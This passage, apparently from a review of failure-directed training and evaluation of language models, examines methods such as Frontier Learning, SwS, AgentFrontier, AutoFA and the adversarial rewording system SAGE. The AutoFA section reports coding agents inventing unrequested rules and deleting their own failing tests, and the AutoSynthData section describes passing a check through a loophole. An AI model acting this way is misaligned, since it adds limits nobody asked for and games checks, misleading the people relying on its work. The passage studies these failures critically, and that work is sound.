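Without past results on the same questions, ProEval has to estimate similarity from the questions' wording. In the strictest test, with a new model and a new benchmark, it still did better than random sampling on six of nine benchmarks. But its error on StrategyQA was 13.4 points, more than twice the error of random sampling.

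ProEval also requires a defined set of questions and a weight for each one. It estimates the failure rate on the benchmark it starts from, so a developer who wants the failure rate in ordinary use must supply a representative sample of users' requests.

Failure-directed training makes the first assumption harder to satisfy. If a developer trains a model on skill B, its results on B will no longer follow the pattern of earlier models. Predictions based on those models will then probably underestimate it on B, and they will overestimate it on skill A if the training damages that skill. Results from earlier versions trained in the same way would help, as would testing both skills directly with more questions. For a final comparison before and after training, running the full benchmark is safer than predicting scores from a dozen answers and other models' records.

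## Frontier Learning and AutoSynthData: tasks that are hard but solvable

A search that only counts failures will also collect failures on impossible tasks, which are not evidence of a weakness. A developer can exclude these tasks by also requiring a success, either from the model itself on another attempt or from a stronger model. Frontier Learning uses the model's own attempts, repeatedly adjusting the settings of a puzzle generator so that the model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. On one task, calculating dice probabilities, this raised accuracy to 71.8%, compared with 33.3% for the best alternative. AutoSynthData and AgentFrontier use a stronger model instead.

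### Why a pass rate of one half gives the most varied rewards

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and its pass rate on a task is p. The mean reward is then p. A success differs from the mean by 1 − p and a failure differs from it by p, so the variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variance, p(1 − p), equals ¼ − (p − ½)². The squared term is zero when p is one half and positive otherwise, so the variance peaks at 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time. It is 0.09 at a pass rate of 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%.

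The probability that two attempts at a task have different results is twice the variance. It is 50% at a pass rate of 50%, 18% at 10%, and 2% at 1%. GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so tasks with more mixed results usually give it more to compare. *LILO* (2025) applies this by prioritizing questions with a high variance of success.

The variance also determines how strongly a group of answers changes the model. In LoopTool's version of GRPO, the average size of the advantages in a group is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. This is 1.00 for 6 correct answers out of 12, but 0.55 for 1 out of 12. The single correct answer in the second group has a large advantage, but the group as a whole changes the model only about half as strongly as the first.

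### Frontier Learning: a generator that follows the model

In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) train models on puzzles that a program generates and checks. In Countdown, for example, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 4, 5 and 7 and a target of 25, one solution is 7 × 4 − 5 + 2. The program's settings include how many numbers it gives, how large they are and the range of the target. Each combination of settings is a "level", and the program can generate as many puzzles as needed at each level.

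Nobody has to rank the levels by difficulty beforehand. After the model has tried a puzzle n times and succeeded s times, the system calculates what the paper calls regret:

regret = 0 if s = 0, and 1 − s/n otherwise

Puzzles that the model always solves or never solves score zero. The highest score, (n − 1)/n, goes to a puzzle that it solves exactly once. A level's regret is the average over its recent puzzles. For a level whose puzzles all have a pass rate of p, the expected value is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p. With eight attempts per puzzle, it compares with the variance as follows:

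| Pass rate | Variance | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The variance treats pass rates of 10% and 90% alike, but regret strongly favours the harder level. This makes sense if training works, because a level at 10% may soon reach 50%, while the model has little left to learn from a level at 90%. To suit this preference, Faro and colleagues change GRPO to divide by the mean absolute deviation of the rewards instead of the standard deviation, so the absolute advantages in every group with both successes and failures add up to the same total. A single success among 12 answers then has an advantage of +6.00 instead of +3.32.

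The system keeps a limited list of levels, which at the start covers the whole range of settings. In each training step, it:

1. draws levels from the list, favouring those with high regret and, to a lesser extent, those it has not used for a while;
2. replaces a few of them with levels chosen at random;
3. changes one setting in some of the others, most often in levels with a pass rate between 5% and 95%;
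4. generates puzzles from the resulting levels, trains the model on them with GRPO and updates the regret scores.

New levels replace those with the lowest priority on the list. The third step changes levels without targeting a particular difficulty, so a new level may be easier or harder than the one it came from. But a level that is too easy or impossible soon has low regret and drops down the list, while one that the model sometimes solves stays near the top. The list therefore gets harder as the model improves. The regret scores need no extra computation because they come from attempts that GRPO already samples.

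### What the moving levels added

Faro and colleagues tested the method on five tasks. In Sokoban the model plans how to push boxes around a grid, and in Largest Island it finds the biggest connected area on a map of ones and zeros. The other three are Countdown, dice probabilities and decimal arithmetic. The closest control, PLR, uses the same regret score but never adds levels to its starting list. The other controls sample the starting levels uniformly, rank them by the size of GRPO's advantages, or draw new levels at random at every step.

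| Task and model | Steps | Best control (%) | PLR (%) | Frontier Learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qwen3-4B-Base | 200 | 44.7 | 44.3 | 50.9 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.2-3B | 200 | 33.8 | 29.0 | 39.2 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 200 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 45.2 |
| Decimal arithmetic, Qwen3-4B-Base | 200 | 31.0 | 27.5 | 34.7 |
| Dice, Qwen3-4B-Base | 500 | 33.3 | 31.2 | 71.8 |
| Largest Island, Olmo3-7B | 500 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 73.7 |

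These results are averages over four training runs, which makes them better than most of the evidence for failure-directed training. If the spreads in the paper are standard deviations, the leads on Sokoban and decimal arithmetic are 1.9 and 1.6 standard errors, so they could be due to chance. The leads on dice and Largest Island are far too large to be due to chance.

On both tasks, the controls stopped improving after about 200 steps. In the dice task, they stalled on the harder levels. Frontier Learning reached 72.6% on hard levels and 20.7% on extra-hard ones, while the standard controls stayed below 5.5% on both.

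On the dice task, adding random levels to PLR raised its score only from 31.2% to 33.5%. Adding levels made by changing one setting of an existing level raised it to 62.5%, and adding both kinds gave the full method's 71.8%. A small change to a level at the edge of the model's ability is much more likely to produce another useful level than a random draw from all the settings. DAPO, which discards puzzles on which every attempt gets the same result, scored only 25.4% with the same total number of attempts.

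The test levels were fixed before training, and the system could not train on their exact settings. But the test levels belong to the same puzzle as the training tasks, so the scores don't show whether a model that has learned to calculate dice probabilities is any better at other mathematics.

Frontier Learning also needs a program that can vary its tasks and always supply the right answer. Such a program avoids the invalid questions that were a problem in ReverseGen, but few kinds of work have one. A single success is also weaker evidence that a task is solvable when the model can guess the answer. The answer in Largest Island is a whole number, so a model could guess it on a small map, and that lucky guess would give the puzzle the highest possible regret.

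### SwS: starting from what the model fails to learn

Frontier Learning sets aside puzzles that the model never solves, but *SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses persistent failures as the source of new problems. It first trains a model with reinforcement learning on existing mathematics problems and records the model's accuracy on each problem in every pass through the data. A problem counts as a weakness if accuracy never reaches 50% and trends downward.

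A problem with accuracies of 30%, 25% and 10% in successive passes would qualify, while one whose accuracy rose from 5% to 30% would not. A problem that the model failed in every attempt would not qualify either, because its accuracy stays at 0% and the published formula requires a negative slope. Liang and colleagues say the rule covers problems that the model consistently fails, so their formula may not match what they meant.

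Llama 3.3 70B extracts the concepts behind the failed problems, such as "properties of equilateral triangles", and combines concepts from the same branch of mathematics into new problems. Branches with higher failure rates get more new problems. A separate reasoning model then solves each problem several times, and SwS keeps the problem only if at least half of the answers agree. Finally, the model being trained attempts the remaining problems, and SwS keeps those with a pass rate in a middle range, such as 25% to 75%. Within that range, the variance of the pass/fail result is at least three quarters of its maximum.

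This last filter also removes many faulty problems, because a model rarely arrives at the same wrong answer as the reference. In one example from the paper, D is the midpoint of BC but BD is 3 longer than DC, which is impossible, and the model's pass rate was 0%. The paper presents another problem as merely "hard", but it is also impossible, because a line in it passes through the centre of a circle and is tangent to the same circle. The model still gave the reference answer, 2, in 6.25% of its attempts. A minimum pass rate of 25% removes this problem, but a rule that accepted any problem with at least one success would have kept it.

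The main control is a model that continued training on the original problems for the same number of steps. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks, two of which are editions of AIME. The paper uses one attempt per AIME question in these averages, but also reports mean AIME scores over 32 attempts. The last column shows the gain recalculated with those steadier scores.

| Qwen2.5 model | Original problems (%) | SwS (%) | Gain | Gain with 32 attempts on AIME |
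|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 40.4 | 42.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 7B | 46.7 | 56.7 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| Math 7B | 51.9 | 58.3 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| 32B | 60.7 | 68.4 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

For the 32B model, nearly half the reported gain disappears. In the single run on AIME 2025, the control solved 2 of the 30 questions and SwS solved 12. Over 32 attempts, they scored 24.6% and 31.8%, so the control's low score in the single run was bad luck.

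The remaining gains are substantial, but they combine the effects of adding more data and targeting the model's failures. The SwS models trained on 40,000 new problems as well as the original set, while the controls trained only on the original. Liang and colleagues come closer to separating these effects with problems from Big-Math, a large existing collection. They added 40,000 problems similar to the model's failures to one training set and 40,000 random ones to another. Training on the problems similar to failures led to higher scores. However, the model soon solved most of the random problems every time, so they were probably easier. A comparison with random problems of equal difficulty would show whether the topics mattered or only the difficulty.

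Difficulty does seem to matter over a longer period. Another experiment compared three sets of new problems, which the model solved in 5 to 7, 3 to 5, or 1 to 4 of 8 attempts. The easiest set gave the best scores at first but then stopped helping, while the hardest gave the longest-lasting improvement. The variance can't predict this because it measures only how mixed the results are now. Pass rates of 25% and 75% have the same variance, but as the model improves, the first moves towards 50% and the second towards 100%. The experiment supports Faro and colleagues' preference for harder tasks, as long as the model sometimes solves them.

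SwS produced much smaller gains without help from other models. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did every step itself, its average was 1.2 points higher than its control's, or 0.4 points higher with 32 attempts on AIME.

### When a stronger model shows that a task is solvable

The SwS filter discards faulty problems, but also valid ones that the model can't yet solve. If a stronger model solves a discarded problem, that is evidence that the problem is valid. The stronger model's solution can also serve as a training example, which is useful because GRPO can't learn from a task that the model being trained never solves.

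ServiceNow, a business-software company, applied this idea to agents that work in company systems. *AutoSynthData* (Esakkiraja, 2026) presents the company's method of generating training data for these agents. According to SnipVote's *ServiceNow CoreAI builds AutoSynthData to turn agent failures into training tasks* (2026), an AI-written digest, the system uses an agent's failures and a stronger teacher's successful attempts to generate new tasks for the same environment, each with an automatic check.

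Suppose an agent has to reassign all the open requests of an employee who has left, and it misses those on the second page of results, but the teacher finds them all. A new task might ask the agent to cancel a departed employee's equipment orders, which also fill more than one page, and the check would count the orders still active at the end. The teacher's success on the first task shows that the environment allows this kind of work, but not that the new task is solvable, so a person or the teacher has to complete that one too. A success can also come from a loophole in the check. For example, the teacher could cancel everyone's orders and still pass if the check looks only at one employee's.

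SnipVote's account is evidence of how AutoSynthData works, but it gives no test scores, so we can't tell from it how much the system helps. Generating tasks for the same environment also makes a fair test harder to design, because tasks in the final test may closely resemble those the agent practised on.

Using a teacher may also save computing time. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) reports that one attempt at a software-engineering task can take tens of minutes. If each attempt took 20 minutes, measuring a pass rate over eight attempts would take 2 hours and 40 minutes per task, or about 2,700 hours of agent time for 1,000 candidates. One attempt by the agent and one by an equally fast teacher would take a quarter of that time, but the result would be less precise.

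### AgentFrontier: sorting questions with two models

Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capability Frontier of LLM Agents with ZPD-Guided Data Synthesis*, build a teacher-student comparison into a system called AgentFrontier. "ZPD" stands for zone of proximal development, a term from educational psychology for the tasks that a learner can do with help but not alone. DeepSeek-R1 writes questions that require facts from three related passages. An agent with access to web search, a browser and Python then makes the questions harder over several rounds. Two models attempt the results, and GPT-4o marks their answers:

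| DeepSeek-R1 without tools | DeepSeek-V3.1 with tools | What happens to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Solves it | Not tested | Used for further pre-training |
| Fails | Solves it at least once in three attempts | Used for fine-tuning |
| Fails | Fails three times | Goes to human reviewers |

The teacher's success helps verify the reference answer only if the teacher and the question-writer make different mistakes. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 fails 1,000 questions, 150 of which have wrong references, and the teacher matches 60% of the correct references. If it matches only 4% of the wrong ones, about 1% of the questions that pass will have wrong references. If it often makes the same mistakes as the question-writer and matches 30% of the wrong ones, that share rises to about 8%. Shared mistakes are a real risk here because both models come from DeepSeek.

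The "student" in this comparison is also a different model from the ones Chen and colleagues train. They fine-tune Qwen3 models on the selected questions, using solutions generated by DeepSeek-V3.1. A question that DeepSeek-R1 can answer from memory may be too hard for a Qwen3 model with 8 or 30 billion parameters, and the sorting would not detect this. The comparison therefore finds questions that are difficult in general, rather than the trained model's own weaknesses.

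The final 30-billion-parameter model scored 28.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a static benchmark of expert questions. Its training included 50 billion tokens of further pre-training as well as 12,000 solutions to the selected questions, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the selection method.

### A test that moves with the learner

Chen and colleagues use the same system to make a test, the ZPD Exam. Its questions come from 30,000 scientific papers published between 2023 and 2025, which they keep separate from the training material. The first version includes only questions that DeepSeek-R1 failed in all three attempts without tools and solved in all three attempts with them. They plan to regenerate the exam as models improve, so that it doesn't become saturated.

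Like LoopTool's failure counts, scores on different versions of the exam can't show progress, because the questions get harder as models improve. The designers use a model to select the questions and remove those it can answer, so without tools that model will always start near zero on a new version, however much it has improved since the previous one.

To measure progress, a developer can either run the old and new models on the same version of the test, or repeat some questions in each version and use item response theory to put the scores on a common scale. Either way, some of the test has to stay fixed. Frontier Learning does this more simply, by changing the training levels while keeping the test levels the same.

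Selecting questions with one model can also distort comparisons between models on the same version of the exam. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 93.1% on the first ZPD Exam, while OpenAI's o3 scored 77.6% and GPT-5 75.0%. The exam contains only questions that another DeepSeek model could reliably solve with tools, which probably favours DeepSeek-V3.1. AgentFrontier's own model, which learned from DeepSeek-V3.1's solutions, scored 93.4%. Scores this high leave little room for improvement on a version meant to mark the limit of current models.

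### AutoFA: finding the cause of a failure

A stronger model's success shows that a task is possible, but not why the weaker model failed. In November 2026 NVIDIA released AutoFA, an open-source toolkit that sorts failures by cause. Barlark's *AutoFA Asks Why Models Fail. Several Answers Involve Studying for the Test* (2026), an AI-written summary of NVIDIA's announcement, describes two stages. AutoFA first classifies failures using a fixed list of categories from Scale AI. A coding agent then reads the records of the model's work, looks for recurring mistakes and writes small Python programs to detect them.

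The fixed categories can be too broad to guide training. On the visual benchmark BabyVision, 89% of failures fell into one category, "observation failure". The second stage added 13 categories, including one for models that won't answer "none". In one case, the model was asked which line on a chart stayed above the others. In all three attempts, it correctly worked out that no line did, reasoned that the answer to a benchmark question is usually a line, and chose yellow. More practice at reading charts would not fix this, but training on questions whose correct answer is "none" might. Such failures made up 26% of the total on BabyVision and 21% on CharXiv, a benchmark of chart questions.

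Some failures came from errors in the benchmarks. Wrong reference answers caused 11% of the failures on CharXiv, and faulty tasks or grading caused 8% of the failures across four visual benchmarks. OpenAI's audit of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks found a far higher share of benchmark errors.

Figures like these depend on who decides whether the task or the model is at fault. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Hu, Shukla and Huang) describes AutoTriage, a system in which a language model investigates failed coding tasks by running the code and tests. The best version reached a kappa of 0.833 with human reviewers, compared with 0.929 between the reviewers themselves, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Weaker judges too often attributed failures to the task and produced plausible but unfounded defences of the agent. A developer who relied on one would overcount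 defects and discard real failures that could have been useful for training.

AutoFA's analysis of coding agents suggests that some failures call for a different reward rather than more examples. In one task, GLM-5.3 had to let programs in a scripting language change one character of a string. It decided, without being told to, that negative positions were not allowed. It then deleted its own test for negative positions and failed the hidden test for them. Such invented rules caused 9 of GLM-5.3's 35 failures, 10 of Kimi K3's 47 and 10 of Qwen 3.8's 48. NVIDIA proposes that an agent should have to justify deleting a failing test and should get little or no reward for doing so.

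In reviews of individual failures, AutoFA's descriptions matched what the model had done in 78% to 90% of cases, compared with 60% to 69% for a simpler method. The two methods tied at 0.75 when NVIDIA pooled the four benchmarks. NVIDIA still plans to link the causes to the training data and rewards that produce them, so there is no evidence yet that training based on AutoFA's categories works better than training on the failures alone.

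## Reliability after repair: trials with adversarial questions and text-to-SQL

So far, there is stronger evidence that training on a model's failures reduces the kinds of failure the developer found than that it makes the model dependable. Models trained on questions that fooled an earlier model usually do better on other questions written to fool models. Their results on independent tests are mixed, and in one large randomized trial they did worse. Few studies check whether a repaired model succeeds every time it repeats a task.

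### Four measures of reliability

A user can't tell from an average score whether the model will succeed every time on the same task, how well it does on its weakest group of inputs, whether it can handle new kinds of input, or which abilities it lost in training.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term "outcome consistency" for how steadily an agent succeeds or fails on repeated attempts at one task. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that k attempts at a task all succeed. (The similarly named pass@k requires only one success in k attempts.) If a model attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, *WRIT* (2026) gives the task a score of

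C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and averages this over all tasks. Three successes in four attempts give a pass^2 of 3/6, or 50%, and a pass^4 of zero.

Suppose two models both succeed in 75% of attempts. One solves three quarters of the tasks every time and never solves the others, so its pass^4 is 75%. The other solves every task three times out of four, so its pass^4 is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. A company could give the first model the tasks it always solves, but would have to check all of the second model's work.

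Current models differ a lot in how consistently they repeat a success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes running 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated pass^20 was only 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success (58.3%) but second on pass^20 (46.9%). These pass^20 figures are slightly too high. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 tasks (8.7%), but its published pass^20 is 11.75%, probably because the estimate raises each task's success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes still counts as 0.36.

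Accuracy on the weakest group is the lowest accuracy among several groups of inputs, such as topics or types of customer. A developer should check it on new data, as with EvalTree's weak nodes, because a group that came last by chance will probably score higher on the next test even without training.

New kinds of input come from a different source than the training failures, such as a benchmark by other people on other texts.

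*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) measures lost abilities by counting the items a model got right before training and wrong afterwards. A net score can hide these losses, but if the model samples its answers, some apparent losses are due to chance. An unchanged model with a pass rate of 80% on every item would get 16% of them right on one run and wrong on the next. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) accounts for this variation by running each task several times and using paired statistical tests to compare the number of successes before and after a change.

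### A randomized trial of questions written to fool a model

Before language models could write good test questions, researchers paid people to write them. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned writers to three groups. All the writers received short Wikipedia passages from the same pool and wrote five questions about each, marking the answers in the text. One group could see BERT's answers and another could see ELECTRA's, and both earned a bonus for every question the model got wrong. The third group wrote ordinary questions with no model. Because the writers were assigned at random, differences between the groups' questions came from the task, not from differences in who chose each task.

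Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets based on BERT's failures, each with about 11,300 questions. For example, if two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, the first set contained those two, the second contained two picked at random from the same five, and the third contained two ordinary questions about the same passage. They trained three models on each set, ten times per model. They also repeated the training with each set added to 23,100 existing questions.

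The table shows the results for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The scores are averages of the published exact-match results, in which an answer counts only if it is identical to the reference. The adversarial tests are three earlier sets of questions that other people wrote to fool models. The other 12 benchmarks come from a shared task on question answering and cover subjects from biomedicine to school textbooks.

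| Training data | 3 adversarial tests (%) | 12 other benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Random questions by the same writers | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary questions | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Existing questions only | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Existing + questions that fooled BERT | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| Existing + random questions by the same writers | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Existing + ordinary questions | 28.7 | 47.7 |

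Training on adversarially written questions raised scores on adversarial tests by eight or nine points. On the other benchmarks, training on ordinary questions gave the best results. BERT showed the same order on those benchmarks, with larger gaps. It scored 33.2% after training on the small set of ordinary questions, and 23.4% and 30.2% after training on the other two small sets.

Most of the damage came from keeping only the questions that had fooled BERT. Models trained on a random selection of the adversarial writers' questions did almost as well on the 12 benchmarks as models trained on ordinary questions, while models trained on the questions that had fooled BERT scored 4.6 points lower. Adding those questions to the existing data lowered the average score from 46.6% to 42.2%, even though it gave the model 50% more examples. Training on them also worked no better than training on the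 random selection when models took the adversarial tests, so the filtering had no visible benefit.

One likely cause is a skewed mix of questions. The development sets had 1,130 questions each, and 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers who wanted the bonus asked for them less often. Wrong reference answers may also have contributed. Checkers reviewed only about a fifth of the questions, and Kaushik and colleagues discarded a writer's work only if at least 20% of the reviewed questions were faulty.

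LoopTool partly avoids these problems by using a judge and mixing in other examples. However, its share of failure-directed examples grew every round, which is worrying given Kaushik and colleagues' results.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that one round of adversarial writing was too little. They ran 20 rounds. For one group of writers, they retrained the model after every round, so the writers had to keep finding new ways to fool it. A second group worked against a model that never changed, and a third wrote without a model.

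The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a passage (natural language inference). To make 20 rounds affordable, Wallace and colleagues used only ten passages. Each group wrote 550 statements per round. At least three other people labelled each statement, and the researchers kept it only if nearly all of them agreed, which left about 7,000 per group in total. The statements became harder when the model kept improving. In round 20, for example, a writer with no model wrote that Michael Faraday's mother was called Margaret, while one facing the retrained model wrote that Faraday had at least nine uncles and aunts.

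The final test had 979 new statements about the same ten passages, written by experts without a model. For the first four rounds, ordinary statements produced the best model. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements from the retrained-model group scored highest, at 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. Wallace and colleagues report that this model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements, which scored about 79% by that figure. The difference was statistically significant. The order was the same when they trained a different model, ALBERT, on the three sets (83.1% for ordinary statements, 84.6% for the unchanging model and 85.8% for the retrained one).

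Kaushik and colleagues found that adversarial data hurts on independent tests, and Wallace and colleagues found that it helps. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the papers used different kinds of independent test. Kaushik and colleagues tested on texts from other sources, while Wallace and colleagues tested on new statements about passages for which the model had already seen around 700 training examples each. When Wallace and colleagues tried two outside tests, HANS and part of MNLI, all three models scored about the same as the model they had started from, so the twenty rounds had improved performance on the ten passages but not on inference in general.

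The number of rounds also matters. Kaushik and colleagues ran one round, with about three training questions per passage, and ordinary data was also better than adversarial data after one round in Wallace and colleagues' experiment. A small adversarial set covers many kinds of difficulty with only a few examples of each, which may be too few to learn from. Wallace and colleagues also trained on every statement that passed the checks, including those that had not fooled the model. Their training data therefore resembled the random set in the earlier trial, which did much better than the set of attempts that had fooled the model.

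Wallace and colleagues suggest that many rounds on many passages would produce a model that is robust in general. That may be true, but ten passages are too few to show it. Adversarial statements also cost about twice as much each as ordinary ones. They were still better value on these passages, because ordinary statements soon stopped helping.

### Estimating the harm before adding data

A developer can also test in advance whether training on a weak group will damage the rest. He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023), in *Targeted Data Generation*, first sort validation examples into clusters and pick those with the most errors. They then train a trial model, M′, on the original data plus part of one weak cluster, and compare it with the original model, M:

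generalization = accuracy of M′ on unseen examples from the cluster − accuracy of M on them

interference = accuracy of M on all validation data − accuracy of M′ on it

High generalization means that more examples of this kind would help, and high interference means that they would do harm elsewhere. He et al. look for the clustering with the largest average difference between the two. EvalTree generates training data for a weak skill without first checking whether more examples would help.

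This difference gives a point of accuracy on a small cluster the same weight as a point on the whole dataset. Suppose there are 5,000 examples, and accuracy rises by 8 points on a cluster of 100 but falls by 0.5 points overall. The difference is 7.5, which looks good, but the model has gained 8 correct answers in the cluster and lost 33 outside it. The clusters He and colleagues finally used had interference close to zero, so this did not affect their results. Interference is also an average, so it can miss serious damage to another small group.

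The estimates did prevent some bad training. On SST, a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, one clustering method produced clusters in which every example had the same label. Training on these clusters improved performance on them by 13 points but lowered overall accuracy by 19, probably because the model learned to give one answer too often. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, every clustering had high interference. He and colleagues inspected the examples and found inconsistent labels, so the data needed cleaning rather than more examples. A trial run confirmed that training brought no benefit.

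For the clusters that passed, GPT-3 wrote new examples and 12 people corrected the labels, each working on one cluster for up to 90 minutes. These are the results on held-out data for MNLI, a larger inference test:

| Accuracy on MNLI (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten weak clusters | 60.57 | 64.85 |
| Weakest cluster | 51.85 | 53.57 |
| All held-out examples | 93.46 | 93.62 |

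The weak clusters improved by more than four points on average, and overall accuracy did not fall. He et al. write that every cluster improved, but in their table three of the ten have the same score as before. One of those three is now the weakest, so the lowest cluster accuracy rose by less than two points. The clusters are also small. The originally weakest one rose from 51.85% to 59.26%, which fits an increase from 14 to 16 correct answers out of 27.

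On SST, He and colleagues also had GPT-3 expand randomly chosen examples instead of examples from the weak clusters. Accuracy on the weak clusters, initially 81.5%, fell to 78.9% with the random examples and rose to 83.0% with the targeted ones. This supports choosing examples from the weak clusters. The overall scores differed by about one point, or five answers on a test of roughly 436 sentences, so they provide little evidence about effects beyond those clusters.

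### SAGE: rewording database questions until a model fails

These experiments used small models that could only classify a text or mark an answer in it. *Beyond Static Rules* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) studies the reliability of larger models on text-to-SQL, which means turning a question in ordinary language into a database query. Its system, SAGE, starts from questions that a model answers correctly and rewords them until the model fails.

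Qwen3-32B, also the judge in LoopTool, reads each question and suggests three weaknesses that might cause a failure, such as confusing two similar columns. It looks up the five most relevant entries in a "Vulnerability Codex", a list of known kinds of failure initially drawn from patterns published by experts. It then changes the question or the descriptions of database columns, whether or not those columns are needed for the answer, but the correct answer must stay the same. "How many customers in Leeds ordered in March?" could become "We're reviewing our Leeds customers. How many of them placed an order in March?" But "How many orders did Leeds customers place in March?" would be invalid, because one customer may have ordered twice.

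Qwen3-32B also checks whether each change is valid. If it is, the target model writes a query, and SAGE runs it and compares the result with the correct one. When the results differ, SAGE writes a general description of the failure and adds it to the codex, merging near-duplicate entries. Suggestions that have not yet caused a failure go into the next round, for up to three rounds.

The vulnerability exposure rate (VER) is

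VER = questions that SAGE broke / questions the model originally answered correctly

Gemma 3 12B answered 823 questions correctly on BIRD, a static text-to-SQL benchmark. SAGE then caused it to fail on 695 of them, a VER of 84.45%. The last column below counts a question as correct only if no attempt caused the model to fail.

| Model on BIRD (%) | Original accuracy | VER, expert patterns | VER, SAGE | Accuracy left after SAGE |
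|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.65 | 54.07 | 84.45 | 8.34 |
| OmniSQL 32B | 63.23 | 52.06 | 77.53 | 14.21 |
| Inf-rl-qwen 32B | 70.53 | 45.84 | 68.95 | 21.90 |

Some of the published figures for Spider, a second benchmark, contradict each other. Gemma's original accuracy of 81.53% and VER of 66.32% imply a remaining accuracy of 27.5%, but the paper reports 12.38%.

### Why a high exposure rate is hard to interpret

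VER depends heavily on the number of attempts. In the first round, SAGE tries each of the three suggestions in one place. In each later round it tries them in all three places, so it may try 3 + 9 + 9 = 21 changes per question. The comparison with expert patterns seems to have used far fewer attempts. Its three published results for Gemma on BIRD are identical to those for SAGE stopped after one round, after at most three attempts per question. Much of the 30-point difference could therefore come from more attempts rather than a better codex. A control with three rounds and an unchanging list of expert patterns would settle this.

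Some of the failures may have nothing to do with the wording, because Wang and colleagues used each model's default sampling settings, under which the same question can get different answers. A model that answers an unchanged question correctly 95% of the time has a 66% chance of failing at least once in 21 independent attempts. Asking the original question 21 times would show how much of the VER comes from ordinary inconsistency, and would also give a pass^21 score. This control seems especially important because changing only the descriptions of irrelevant columns still broke 48% of Gemma's correct answers.

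The chance of including an invalid change also grows with the size of the set. On 100 examples, Qwen3-32B's checks agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89.3% of the time. GPT-5.1 reviewed 2,000 changes that Qwen3-32B had accepted and also accepted 93.15% of them. If the other 6.85% did alter the correct answer, and invalid changes occur independently, a set of 21 would contain at least one 78% of the time.

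SAGE very probably found many real weaknesses, since most of the accepted changes keep the meaning. But a VER of 84% doesn't mean that a user who rewords a question has an 84% chance of getting a wrong answer. Gemma produced about one distinct failure for every five attempts, which is closer to what a user would experience, although SAGE's wordings are harder than most people's.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a codex learned from one model helps to break another. Each model's own codex raised its VER by 10.9 to 18.5 points over expert patterns, and OmniSQL's codex raised Gemma's by 13.7 points. These gains are smaller than those in the main results and are probably a better estimate of what the codex adds. With Gemma's codex and only one round, SAGE broke 65.8% of GPT-4o's correct answers. This transfer suggests that different models share weaknesses, but invalid changes would also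 transfer, because any model that correctly answers a question whose meaning has changed will appear to fail. Only 10% to 11% of the failures fell outside categories that researchers had already described.

### What fine-tuning on 1,580 samples changed

For the repair experiment, Wang and colleagues ran SAGE on Gemma with 1,000 questions from BIRD's training set and collected 1,580 changed questions that caused failures. They fine-tuned a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, on these and tested it on BIRD's development set, both with the original questions and after a SAGE search.

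| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 42.63% | 52.87% |
| Accuracy left after SAGE | 4.37% | 9.58% |
| Share of correct answers that survived SAGE | 10.3% | 18.1% |
| Attempts per distinct failure | 3.61 | 4.59 |

The third row divides the second by the first, assuming that Wang and colleagues calculated these scores as in their main results. This separates resistance to rewording from the general rise in accuracy. If the share had stayed at 10.3%, accuracy after SAGE's rewording would have risen only to 5.4%, so most of the gain from 4.37% to 9.58% reflects greater resistance. But SAGE could still make the model fail on more than four fifths of the questions it had answered correctly. And because SAGE also produced the training examples, the test doesn't show whether the model would handle another group's rewordings better.

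The ten-point gain on the original questions was measured without a comparison model. Fine-tuning on ordinary BIRD questions would probably also have raised the score, by teaching the model the benchmark's style of question and query. Untargeted examples achieved 40% of the gain in EvalTree's experiment, but the share here is unknown. Training another model on the 1,000 unchanged questions would have been an easy control.

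The BIRD result shows that the repair did no obvious overall damage on that benchmark. Wang and colleagues used Spider in the search but report no Spider score after the fine-tuning. They also report no results by question type or over repeated runs. The experiment therefore covers only part of one of the four measures, lost abilities, and only as a net score.

### Repeated runs and lost abilities in recent work

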